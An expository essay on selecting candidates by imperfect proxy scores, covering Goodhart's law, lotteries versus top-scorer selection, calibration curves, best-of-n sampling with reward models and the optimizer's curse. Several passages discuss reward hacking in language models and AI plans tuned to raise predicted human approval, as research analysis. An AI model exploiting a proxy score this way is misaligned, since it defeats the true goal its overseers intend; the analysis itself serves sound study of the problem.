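# Choosing by an imperfect score: when a random draw among candidates does better or worse than taking the top one

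## Candidates, proxy scores and what it means to average

Choosing by proxy means picking among candidates using a measurable score that stands in for the quality the chooser cares about. Employers rank applicants by tests and interviews because they can't yet observe how well an applicant will do the job. Research funders rank proposals by referees' marks. Developers of language models (programs that generate text) have a model write several answers to one question and keep the answer that a separate scoring model rates highest. These scores are always partly wrong, and the highest score tends to overstate the candidate's quality.

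The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which grew out of a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern. The adage does not help someone with imperfect scores decide whether to take the top scorer anyway, correct the scores first, blend the candidates, or draw lots. Some funders do draw lots, and in some settings this works better than taking the top scorer.

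### Scores, true values and errors

Let V be a candidate's true value, meaning how good the candidate is by the chooser's standard, and let U be the proxy score. The error X is defined as U − V, so U = V + X holds for any score. The important questions are whether X is independent of V, whether it is equally large for every candidate, and how often it is enormous.

In hiring, for example, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiles estimates of how strongly common selection tools correlate with later job performance. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42. Tests of general mental ability, the stand-out tool in earlier work at 0.51, were at 0.31, and a later update puts them at 0.23. The correlations also vary considerably between workplaces. For structured interviews, the correlation would be 0.18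 or less in about one workplace in ten.

Suppose the relation is a straight line, and measure both interview score and performance in standard deviations from the average. An applicant who interviews two standard deviations above average is then expected to perform 0.84 above average. An employer who took the score at face value has overestimated this person by 1.16 standard deviations, more than half of the apparent advantage, and will be badly disappointed. An applicant picked by lot would be expected to perform at the average, so the employer has still done much better than a lottery would have done, though people who hear only about the disappointment often conclude that the selection failed.

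### Three different things to average

"Averaging" can mean at least three things here, and an argument in favour of one is usually no argument for the others.

A random draw averages the outcome in expectation. When the chooser picks by chance among some or all of the candidates, the expected true value is the average of their true values, weighted by each one's chance of being picked. The chooser still gets only one candidate, and the error in that candidate's score is not averaged away. The Austrian Science Fund makes part of its selection by chance in its 1000 Ideas programme for high-risk research. According to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, the fund's board screens anonymised proposals, an international jury decides which of the remaining ones deserve funding, and partial randomisation settles the final awards among those.

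Averaging scores changes the candidates' ranking but not the candidates themselves. An employer might give each applicant an interview, a knowledge test and a work sample, average the results, and hire the top scorer. If k measurements have independent errors of equal variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/k. Averaging does not reduce errors that the measurements share. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of one to five tools from a set of five and found a mean correlation with performance of 0.47, above the 0.42 for the best single tool in their list. A random draw leaves each candidate's error unchanged and changes only the chance of picking that candidate.

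The solutions themselves can also be averaged, as when a committee takes the midpoint of two proposed budgets or a program takes the answer that most of its attempts agree on. A blend is a new candidate with its own true value, which may be higher or lower than that of both ingredients. For example, the midpoint of two noisy estimates of a length is often better than either estimate, but the midpoint of two good routes around opposite sides of a lake runs through the water.

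### Three applicants

Three applicants, Ada, Ben and Cal, have proxy scores of 10, 8 and 5. Ben's true value is 7 and Cal's is 3. Ada's true value is 9, 6 or 1, depending on how much her score overstates it. The table gives the expected true value of each way of choosing.

| Choice | Ada worth 9 | Ada worth 6 | Ada worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Ada, the top scorer | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between Ada and Ben | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
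| Draw among all three | 6.33 | 5.33 | 3.67 |
| Take Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An equal-chance draw beats hiring the top scorer exactly when the other candidates in the draw are worth more, on average, than the top scorer. A coin toss between Ada and Ben therefore beats hiring Ada if she is worth less than Ben's 7, and a draw that also includes Cal beats it if she is worth less than 5, the average of Ben and Cal. If Ada is worth 9, any draw loses value. If she is worth 1, both draws gain value, but they recover only part of what hiring her loses. In the middle column she is worth 6, so the coin toss gains half a point over hiring her, while the three-way draw loses two thirds of a point.

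A draw can also favour high scores without always taking the highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule called soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λU). When λ is zero, every candidate has an equal chance, and as λ grows the rule approaches taking the top scorer. At λ = 0.5 it would hire Ada 69 per cent of the time, Ben 25 per cent and Cal 6 per cent, giving expected true values of 8.15, 6.08 and 2.64 in the three columns. In the middle column, that is slightly better than hiring Ada and worse than the coin toss.

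### No draw beats the best single candidate

In the bottom row of the table, whenever a draw beats hiring Ada, hiring Ben beats the draw. This follows because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

The rule also holds under uncertainty, provided it compares expected values. Suppose the employer cannot tell which column is the real one and thinks all three equally likely. Ada's expected true value is then 5.33 and Ben's is 7, so Ben should get the job. A coin toss between them is worth only 6.17. If the employer is instead 80 per cent sure that Ada is worth 9, with 10 per cent on each of the other possibilities, her expected value is 7.9 and she should get the job, while the coin toss is worth 7.45. In general, if mᵢ is the expected true value of candidate i given everything the chooser knows, and the draw picks that candidate with probability wᵢ, then the draw is worth Σ wᵢmᵢ,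 which is at most the largest mᵢ. Icard (2019) makes the general point in *Why Be Random?* that expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a mixture, so no mixture is worth more than its best component. Jacob Steinhardt, who defends randomness in the essay *The Power of Noise*, concedes this at the start and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in support.

The top scorer may not be the best candidate given what the chooser knows, so the rule does not justify hiring the top scorer. When someone else is the best candidate, a random draw can do better than taking the top scorer. If it does, the chooser was misinterpreting the scores and would do better still by interpreting them correctly.

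Icard's argument also has conditions, and real lotteries tend to rely on cases where those conditions fail. One condition is that a candidate's worth does not depend on how it was chosen. This fails against an opponent who learns the chooser's strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where unpredictability is itself valuable. Repeated choices also differ, since a diner may order an unknown dish for the sake of later visits, though on the last visit the familiar favourite is the sensible order. Icard also proves that access to randomness helps an agent with limited memory, even one that is otherwise ideally rational. When candidates tie, a random draw among them is as good as any other way of choosing.

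Steinhardt's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns choosers who have no probabilities to average with. Suppose that one of two applicants is worth 9 and the other 1, and the employer has no idea which. Choosing either one outright guarantees only 1, whereas tossing a coin guarantees an expected value of 5 whichever applicant is better. An employer who puts even odds on the two possibilities expects 5 from any choice, and so sees no advantage in the coin. The coin does help an employer who distrusts all such odds and wants a guarantee that holds in the worst case. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to judge a choice by its average or by its worst case.

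Defenders of the Austrian lottery argue mostly that the proposals above the line are tied, meaning that experts cannot reliably separate them, so ranking them further wastes effort. Vingre's evaluation found that, compared with conventional funding, partial randomisation weakened the link between winning a grant and the applicant's earlier citation record, and that citation outcomes varied more widely. About a quarter of awardees reported that their projects had failed to meet their original objectives. These findings don't settle whether the lottery's winners were worth more than the jury's favourites would have been, because the comparison programme also offers larger and longer grants. A wider spread benefits only a funder who values rare successes enough to accept the extra failures, and that preference should be part of the definition of true value from the start.

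### The calibration curve

Three applicants fit in a table, but a language model can produce thousands of candidate answers, and the chooser then needs to know what a given position in the ranking is worth on average. Rank all the candidates a source might produce by proxy score, and give each a quantile u between 0 and 1, so that a candidate at u = 0.9 outscores 90 per cent of the others. The calibration curve is the expected true value at each position:

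Q(u) = E[V | the proxy score lies at quantile u].

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of language-model answers on this curve, using a framework it credits to Khalaf and colleagues. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or taking logarithms of positive scores, does not change it.

Now take any rule that samples candidates independently and chooses by looking only at their scores. The rule places some weight w(u) on each quantile, with the weights adding up to one. Given a candidate's score, nothing else about how the rule reached that candidate bears on its true value. Hence

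expected true value of the choice = ∫₀¹ Q(u) w(u) du.

A blind draw has w(u) = 1 everywhere, so its expected value is the plain average of the curve. A random draw from the top tenth, an example of a quantilizer, has weight 10 above u = 0.9 and zero below. Best-of-n, which means sampling n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, has weight n·u^(n−1). A candidate at quantile u is kept if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), and the factor n arises because any of the n candidates could be the one kept. Setting n = 1 gives the blind draw, while at n = 64 about 47 per cent of the weight falls in the top hundredth of the ranking.

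So a defect too small to show up in any overall measure of the score's quality can decide the result. Suppose true value runs on a scale from 0 to 1 and Q(u) = u − u²⁰. This curve climbs steadily until about the 85th percentile, then collapses to zero at the very top. The integral gives n/(n+1) − n/(n+20) for best-of-n:

| Candidates sampled (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
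| Expected true value | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Taking the top-scoring of four candidates is clearly better than a random draw, taking the top of twenty is exactly as good, and taking the top of sixty-four is less than half as good. The columns use the same candidates and scores and differ only in how many candidates are sampled.

A downturn like this can happen only if the curve Q itself falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove that if Q never falls, the expected true value of best-of-n never falls as n grows, so the top scorer is never worse in expectation than a blind draw. In their proof, an extra candidate changes the choice only if it outscores the current leader. The expected true value then changes by the difference in Q between the two positions, which cannot be a loss if Q never falls. The highest-scoring answers are sometimes worse than average in practice,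 though not often. Among 65 pairings of a task with a reward model (a trained model that scores outputs), Gui and colleagues found six in which answers in the top eighth of scores were worth less than the average answer, all in code generation.

Khalaf and colleagues list four paths that true value can take as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem that no other path is possible, whatever the true value looks like, is too strong. With the calibration curve Q(u) = u − u²⁰ + u⁴⁰⁰, the expected true value of best-of-n rises to 0.65 at n = 5, falls to 0.35 at n = 80, and is back up to 0.73 at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that expected true value has no more turning points than the calibration curve, so the four paths are the complete list for curves with at most one turning point.

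In terms of the curve, the rule about draws is that no score-based draw can average more than the highest point of Q, because the weights add up to one. In the example that point is 0.81, and a chooser who knew the curve would look for a candidate near the 85th percentile rather than one with a higher score.

Finding the curve requires labelled data, meaning a pool of candidates whose true values are known. One pool provides many subsets to average over. OpenAI's post on measuring Goodhart's law in best-of-n sampling describes an estimator that takes every possible subset of size n from a ranked pool and averages the true values of the winners. Ada, Ben and Cal form three possible pairs. Ada wins two of them and Ben wins the third, so best-of-2 is worth two thirds of Ada's value plus one third of Ben's, which is 8.33, 6.33 or 3, depending on what Ada is worth.

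### Disappointment and lost value

The disappointment is the expected amount by which the chosen candidate's proxy score exceeds its true value. It can be large even when each candidate's score is right on average, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Reducing disappointment is a different aim from choosing a better candidate, and the two aims can conflict.

In the column where Ada is worth 6, hiring her brings a disappointment of 4, the coin toss with Ben 2.5, and the three-way draw 2.33. The three-way draw therefore has the lowest disappointment, but also the lowest expected worth. If Ada is worth 9, the three-way draw has a lower expected worth than hiring her and a higher disappointment, 1.33 against 1. A simpler way to cut disappointment is to subtract three points from everybody's score. This lowers the forecast by three but doesn't change the ranking, so the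 same person gets the job.

Much of the formal work on Goodhart's law is an attempt to separate these things. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the proxy further is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case. As the minimum proxy score rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining candidates tends to zero, but their expected true value keeps rising towards its maximum.

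Hiring provides an example of the benign case. Scores correlate less with performance among the people hired than among all applicants, because hiring removes most of the range of scores. Sackett and colleagues spend much of their paper on how to correct for this. A weak correlation among the people selected is therefore poor evidence that choosing by score did harm. The labels also don't settle whether choosing by score is better than a lottery. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's version, the weak law requires only that expected true value stay below its maximum, and a candidate can be well short of that maximum and still far better than one drawn at random.

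### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The usual classification of the causes of Goodhart's law comes from Scott Garrabrant, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops it into simple models. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for its error, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur in unusual conditions where the ordinary relation between score and value no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the chooser intervenes to raise the score in a way that does not raise the value, as when a teacher changes the marks. In adversarial Goodhart, other people learn what the proxy is and exploit it for their own aims.

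Regressional Goodhart can do harm when the noise is prone to extreme values, despite its reputation as the harmless kind. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the noise is Gaussian, and the candidates above a high threshold are overrated but still better than the rest. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated firms whose performance was skill plus luck that was drawn once and stayed fixed, and removed the worst performers in every period. With Gaussian luck, the share of skilled firms among the survivors kept rising. With luck from a distribution prone to extreme values, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its starting value of one half, even though nobody manipulated the scores.

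Regressional and extremal effects both arise just from selecting among a fixed supply of candidates, and a calibration curve measured on that supply captures them together. Causal and adversarial effects change the supply. If an employer measures the curve on this year's applicants and then publishes the interview questions, some of next year's top scorers will be people who rehearsed. The old curve does not describe them, so the employer has to measure a new one.

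## Equal Gaussian noise: drawing at random only loses value

The simplest case has a fixed supply of candidates and errors that are independent of their true values. Let the true value V and the error X be Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score U = V + X then has variance 2, half of it from error.

In this case a candidate with score u has an expected true value of u/2. V and X have the same distribution and are added to give the score, so on average each contributes half of it. A candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is noise on average. The true values of candidates with that score vary around 1.5 with a variance of 1/2. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, start from the same kind of relationship, in which expected true value is a linear function of the score. They call such a proxy "inefficient, but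 it's not doomed".

### Ten candidates

Suppose the chooser has ten such candidates. Their expected scores come from the order statistics of the Gaussian, meaning the average position of the highest draw, the second highest and so on. For n draws from a standard Gaussian, with ranks r counted from the top, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the formula

E(r, n) = n! / ((r−1)! (n−r)!) · ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(r−1) Φ(x)^(n−r) φ(x) dx,

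where φ is the density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The two powers give the probability that r − 1 draws land above x and n − r land below it, and the factorials count the ways of sharing out the draws. For ten draws the top three values are 1.539, 1.001 and 0.656.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1, so the expected scores of the top three candidates are 1.414 times as large: 2.18, 1.42 and 0.93. Their expected true values are half of that, 1.09, 0.71 and 0.46. Halving is valid even for the top scorer because the candidates are independent, so only a candidate's own score gives information about its true value. The expected true value of a random draw from the top three is the average of their expected true values, and the other draws are calculated the same way.

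| Rule | Expected score | Expected true value | Disappointment | Chance of a below-average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top scorer | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 9% |
| Toss a coin between the top two | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Draw from the top three | 1.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 18% |
| Draw from the top five | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Draw from all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A random draw reduces disappointment and true value by the same amount. Drawing from the top three instead of taking the top scorer cuts both by 31 per cent, and drawing at random from all the candidates removes both. A chooser who only wants an honest forecast can take the top scorer and announce half of the score, without losing any true value.

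The last column shows that drawing at random doesn't reduce the risk of a below-average pick either. Given a score u, the chance that the true value is below average is Φ(−u/√2), which is one minus the score's quantile. With ten candidates, the expected quantile at rank r is 1 − r/11, so the top scorer is below average exactly one time in eleven, the runner-up two times in eleven, and so on.

The top scorer will still often be worse than another candidate. The top two scores are 0.76 apart on average, and at that gap the runner-up is better about 35 per cent of the time. The best of the ten has an average true value of 1.54, and the top scorer's true value averages 71 per cent of that. But a coin toss between the top two is as likely to pick the runner-up when it is worse as when it is better, so it loses 0.19 on average compared with taking the top scorer.

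More noise shrinks the gains but doesn't change the ranking of the rules. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, they account for nine tenths of the variation in scores. The top scorer then has an expected score of 4.87 but an expected true value of only 0.49, so its score is a terrible forecast. Taking it is still better than drawing at random from the top three, which yields an expected true value of 0.34, or from all the candidates, which yields 0. More candidates help, with diminishing returns. In the original case, the top scorer's expected true value is 1.77 among a hundred candidates and 2.29 among a thousand, and the disappointment grows by the same amounts.

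A lottery can also take the form of random noise added to the scores. Suppose the chooser adds an independent Gaussian number to each of the ten scores, with the same variance as the scores, and takes the highest total. The expected true value drops from 1.09 to 0.77. In *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, Lu and Smits (2026) prove that if the number of places is fixed and every error grows by the same factor, the share of selected candidates who exceed any given quality standard can't rise. This holds for any joint distribution of true value and error. Adding independent Gaussian noise to a Gaussian error amounts to scaling it up, so the theorem covers this lottery. If the error isn't Gaussian, the added noise can change the shape of its distribution as well as its spread, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

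Lu and Smits also describe how more noise can raise the average quality of those accepted when the chooser accepts everyone above a fixed cutoff instead of filling a fixed number of places. With independent Gaussian errors, this happens only if a noise-free assessment would accept more than about 80 per cent of candidates. The noise then excludes more people than it lets in. Many of those excluded are barely above the cutoff, so rejecting them raises the average even though more of the decisions are wrong. Someone who compares two admission procedures by the average quality of those admitted may therefore prefer the worse one.

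### Why the top scorer is best: log-concave errors

The result requires errors that are independent of true value and have a log-concave density, meaning that the slope of the density's logarithm never increases. Neither the true values nor the errors have to be Gaussian. The Gaussian distribution qualifies because the logarithm of its density is a downward-opening parabola. The uniform distribution also qualifies, as does the Laplace, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak.

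To see why this is enough, let f be the error density and compare a score s with a higher score s′. A candidate with true value v gets score s with density f(s − v) and score s′ with density f(s′ − v), so the ratio f(s′ − v)/f(s − v) is the likelihood of s′ relative to s for that candidate. The logarithm of this ratio is the change in log f over a step of length s′ − s that starts at s − v. A larger v starts the step further left, and because log f is concave, the change over the step is then at least as large. The ratio therefore never falls as v grows. This means that moving from s to s′ shifts probability from lower true values to higher ones, so the expected true value can't go down.

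The calibration curve Q therefore never falls, whatever the distribution of V. In any pool, the top scorer has the highest or joint-highest expected true value given the scores, so no random draw can do better on average.

The chooser's attitude to risk doesn't matter much either. By the same argument, *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that every quantile of the true value never falls as the score rises. So neither a cautious chooser who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes nor a gambler who cares about the best tenth has a reason to pass over the top scorer.

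For Gaussian errors with variance σ², Gui and colleagues show that expected true value rises with the score s at the rate Var(V | U = s)/σ². This is the variance in true value that remains once the score is known, divided by the variance of the error. In the example, it is 1/2 divided by 1, which matches the slope of u/2. Because a variance can't be negative, expected true value never falls as the score rises. If true values take only a few levels, the curve is steep at scores that leave the level uncertain and nearly flat at scores where one level is almost certain.

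An expected value that never falls as the score rises can still stay flat over a range of scores, and a random draw within that range loses nothing. Suppose that half of all candidates are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and that errors are uniform between −1 and 1. A candidate who scores below 0 must be worth 0, and one who scores above 1 must be worth 1, but every score in between is equally likely from either kind. A candidate who scores 0.9 therefore has the same expected value as one who scores 0.1. A lottery between them is harmless, as it is between the research proposals that experts can't separate.

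The guarantee does not extend beyond log-concave errors. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the ratio argument works exactly when the error density is log-concave. Gui and colleagues add that for any other smooth, everywhere positive error density, some population with just two levels of true value has a calibration curve that falls somewhere. A chooser who knows only that errors are independent therefore can't be sure that the top scorer is the best choice. In practice, heavy-tailed errors are the main case where log-concavity fails.

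### Independent errors of any shape

Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, show how the guarantee can fail with ordinary errors. In their example, a journal receives papers of which 10 per cent deserve a C+, 40 per cent a B−, 40 per cent a B+ and 10 per cent an A−. Referees grade a paper correctly four times in five, and otherwise miss by two grades, up or down with equal chance. If C+ counts as 6, B− as 7, B+ as 9 and A− as 10, the average submission is worth 8.

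If the editor publishes only papers graded A or A+, the top 5 per cent, their average true grade is 9.2, because four in five are B+ papers that were graded too high by chance. Lowering the bar to A− adds another 8 per cent of papers, all truly worth an A−, and raises the average to 9.7. An editor with one slot left should prefer a paper graded A− to one graded A.

Lagziel and Lehrer prove that this can happen for any bounded true value. Some independent and symmetric error always exists for which a lower cutoff picks out nearly the best candidates while a higher one does no better than accepting everybody. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, strengthens part of this by constructing errors for which the candidates above the lower cutoff are better at every quality standard, and not merely on average. (Heinsalu's errors need not be symmetric.)

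In all of these examples, the stricter cutoff does worse than a laxer one but no worse than a blind draw. The journal's top 5 per cent are worth 9.2, against 8 for a paper picked at random. Independence alone guarantees that any rule giving more weight to higher scores does at least as well as a blind draw.

To prove it, let w(U) be the weight that a rule places on a score, relative to a blind draw, so that w averages to 1. Suppose that w never falls as the score rises, which is true of best-of-n, of a draw from any top fraction and of soft best-of-n. Now hold the error fixed at some value x. Because V is independent of X, this leaves the distribution of V unchanged. Take two independent candidates with true values V and V′ and the same error x. The product

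(V − V′) · (w(V + x) − w(V′ + x))

is never negative, because the candidate with the higher true value also has the higher score and so at least as much weight. The expectation of this product is twice the covariance between V and w(V + x), so the covariance isn't negative either. That means

E[V · w(V + x)] ≥ E[V] · E[w(V + x)].

Averaging both sides over all errors x gives E[V · w(U)] ≥ E[V]. The left side is the expected true value of the rule's choice, and the right side is that of a blind draw.

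Kwa and Thomas set the special case of a cutoff as an exercise, to show that when error is independent of true value, optimisation "always produces a plan that is no worse than random". They don't think independence usually holds. For example, they expect more complicated AI safety plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. If the size of the errors varies with true value, holding the error fixed changes the distribution of V, so the proof no longer applies and the top scorer can be worse than a random draw.

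A reviewer commenting under the same essay rejects the assumption more firmly. The reviewer argues that people choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, and that in other conditions it may be unrelated to the goal or even opposed to it. For example, smiles on human-looking faces indicate happy humans only while most such faces belong to humans. The objection seems right about many proxies, but it concerns extremal Goodhart and does not affect the theorem for independent errors.

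### How hard to push

In reply to a question from Scott Garrabrant, John Maxwell wrote that if a proxy consists of the thing one wants plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". John Wentworth quotes this in the essay *Constructing Goodhart* and concludes that "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect". Wentworth uses "Goodhart effect" to mean that optimising the proxy gives a worse result than not optimising at all. The disappointment of 1.09 in the Gaussian example doesn't count as one, since the top scorer is also 1.09 better than a blind draw.

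Wentworth and Maxwell are both right when the errors are log-concave. For other independent errors, Wentworth is still right about how optimising compares with not optimising, but Maxwell's advice on how hard to optimise is too strong, because the journal's editor gets lower quality by being stricter.

Wentworth uses the old story of Soviet nail factories, which were judged by the number of nails they made, to explain why Goodhart effects are nevertheless so common. A factory's economic value depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so the nail count is a good guide to how many machines to install. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so a manager who cares only about the count will shrink the mould.

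Even this does no harm on average if the factory starts with a random mould, which is as likely to be too big as too small. But managers of real factories have usually already made every improvement that makes no measure worse, so producing more nails has to make them smaller or weaker. The loss may not come at once, since a needlessly perfectionist factory may benefit from a push for quantity, but pushing further eventually does harm.

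In a geometric example from the discussion under *Constructing Goodhart*, whether maximising a proxy helps depends on where the chooser starts. Candidates are points (x, y) in a disc of radius √2 around the origin. Their true value is x + y, but the proxy is x because y is hard to measure. The best point is (1, 1), worth 2, while the point with the highest proxy is (√2, 0), worth 1.41. Someone who starts at (1, 1) and maximises x therefore loses 0.59. But someone who samples points uniformly from the disc should pick the one with the highest x, because the values of y average out to zero at every x. The expected true value is therefore x, and the calibration curve rises all the way to the edge.

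### Candidates found by search

The proofs assume that the chooser samples candidates first and then looks at their scores. Much optimisation instead uses gradient ascent, which starts from one candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Garrabrant asked whether a high score reached this way is worth as much as the same score found by sampling. Garrabrant suspected it is worth less, and worried in particular about AI systems that tune their plans to raise the approval predicted by a model of a human.

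Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested this with small neural networks. One network computed the true value, taking ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returning one number in the same range. It had three hidden layers of ten units, and they trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy learned them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained on the true function's values at 50 random points.

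They then sampled a million points at random and recorded the proxy score and true value of each. Next they moved the same points uphill on the proxy for 50 steps and recorded both numbers again. They sorted both sets of points into narrow bands of proxy score and, in each band, subtracted the average true value of the sampled points from the average true value of the optimised points. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

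At the same proxy score, points found by gradient descent fairly consistently had lower true value than points found by sampling. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradient instead of its values. With this proxy, points found by gradient descent had higher true value than sampled points with the same score.

As a check, they replaced the gradient steps with best-of-100 sampling and found no difference from plain sampling. The theory predicts this, because best-of-n leaves the calibration curve unchanged. They also confirmed that the proxy scores of the two groups within a band differed by at most 0.01.

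The result plausibly arises because 50 values in ten dimensions barely constrain the slopes between them, and gradient descent follows those slopes. For example, suppose a landscape has two hills with equal base area, and both have a proxy score of 1 at the top. On the first hill, the score equals the true value, and a broad plateau covers half of the area. On the second, the score is pure error and the true value is zero. This hill narrows to a spike, with only 1 per cent of its area near the top. A randomly sampled point with a score close to 1 lies on the first hill about 98 per cent of the time, so its expected true value is about 0.98. A climber who starts at a random spot and always goes uphill ends on the spike half of the time, so the expected true value is only 0.5 for the same score.

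Climbing still does better than drawing a point at random in this landscape. If the slopes of the real hill are worth 0.5 on average, a random point is worth 0.375. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true there, because it compared points with equal proxy scores, and gradient descent normally reaches higher scores than sampling does. Its optimised points may have been better than random ones overall, even though they were worth less than their scores suggested. The networks were also tiny, and the reversal shows that the answer depends on how the proxy was built.

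A calibration curve measured on random samples can therefore be wrong in either direction for candidates found by search. The curve has to be measured on candidates that the same search produced, with the same proxy and about the same number of steps.

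## Options measured with unequal precision: correct the scores before choosing

People often have much better evidence about some options than others. A funder may have several large trials of one charity's programme but only a rough calculation for another's. If the rough estimate is higher, the funder has to decide how much of the difference to believe.

### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider a decision maker who has an unbiased estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest estimate. Unbiased means that repeated estimates U of the same option would average to its true value V, or E[U | V] = V. The chosen option is still worth less, on average, than its estimate.

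Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the chosen option and b the option that is really best. Then

U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(c) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no option scores higher than c. The last difference is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, so it averages zero, and the disappointment must average at least zero. The proof doesn't need Gaussian errors, independence or equal precision.

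Smith and Winkler simulated options whose estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. If three options are all worth 0, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option disappoints by 0.85 on average. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option's higher value then more often gives it the highest estimate. The table shows this for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ.

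| Spacing Δ | Disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in the original simulation had made them much too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 at a spacing of 1), and the old figures still circulate. At that spacing, the top scorer is worth about 0.68 on average and a blind draw is worth 0, so taking the top scorer is a good decision even though its score is too high on average.

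Shared errors weaken the curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and the analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by one point. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the average disappointment is half a point. If both estimates rest on the same guess, such as how much oil a field holds, they are either both too high or both too low, and the average disappointment is zero.

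Some remedies correct only the forecast for the winner. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) gives confidence intervals that account for how the winner was chosen, and estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy can also change which option is chosen. They note that unbiasedness describes the average score for a given true value, whereas the chooser knows the score and wants the average true value given that score. Calculating this requires a prior, which is the distribution of true values before any measurement. The chooser uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each score, then ranks the options by their expected true values.

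Suppose that true values have a Gaussian prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that a score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The corrected score is

αU + (1 − α)m, where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This correction is called shrinkage. A precise score has an α close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one ends up close to the prior mean. Less precise scores should also be shrunk more in many non-Gaussian cases. Vaeth (2025) proves this for any symmetric, log-concave prior and any symmetric error distribution with a single peak, under a suitable definition of precision.

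If the prior and the noise levels are right, correcting the scores before choosing makes the average disappointment zero. Given all the scores, each option's expected true value equals its corrected score. The choice depends only on the scores, so this also holds for whichever option wins. A commenter under Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) objects that the corrected estimates have the same problem as the original ones. That is partly true if the prior is wrong, because some of the optimizer's curse then remains.

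If all options share one prior and are equally noisy, α is the same for all of them, so correcting the scores doesn't change their order, as with equal Gaussian noise. In his post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. That is right for equally noisy options, but when precision differs, ranking by the uncorrected scores can also produce bad decisions.

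Suppose two options have true values with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Option A scores 10 with a noise standard deviation of 10, and option B scores 6 with a noise standard deviation of 2. For A, α is 25/125, or 0.2, so its expected true value is 2.0. For B, α is 25/29, or 0.86, so its expected true value is 5.2.

| Choice | Expected score | Expected true value | Disappointment |
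|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, the top scorer | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Toss a coin | 8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Correct the scores and take B | 6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

The coin toss beats the top scorer by 1.6 because it picks B half the time. It helps only because the ranking was wrong, and correcting the ranking gains twice as much. A would have needed a score of almost 26 to rank first after the correction. A still turns out to be the better option about one time in four.

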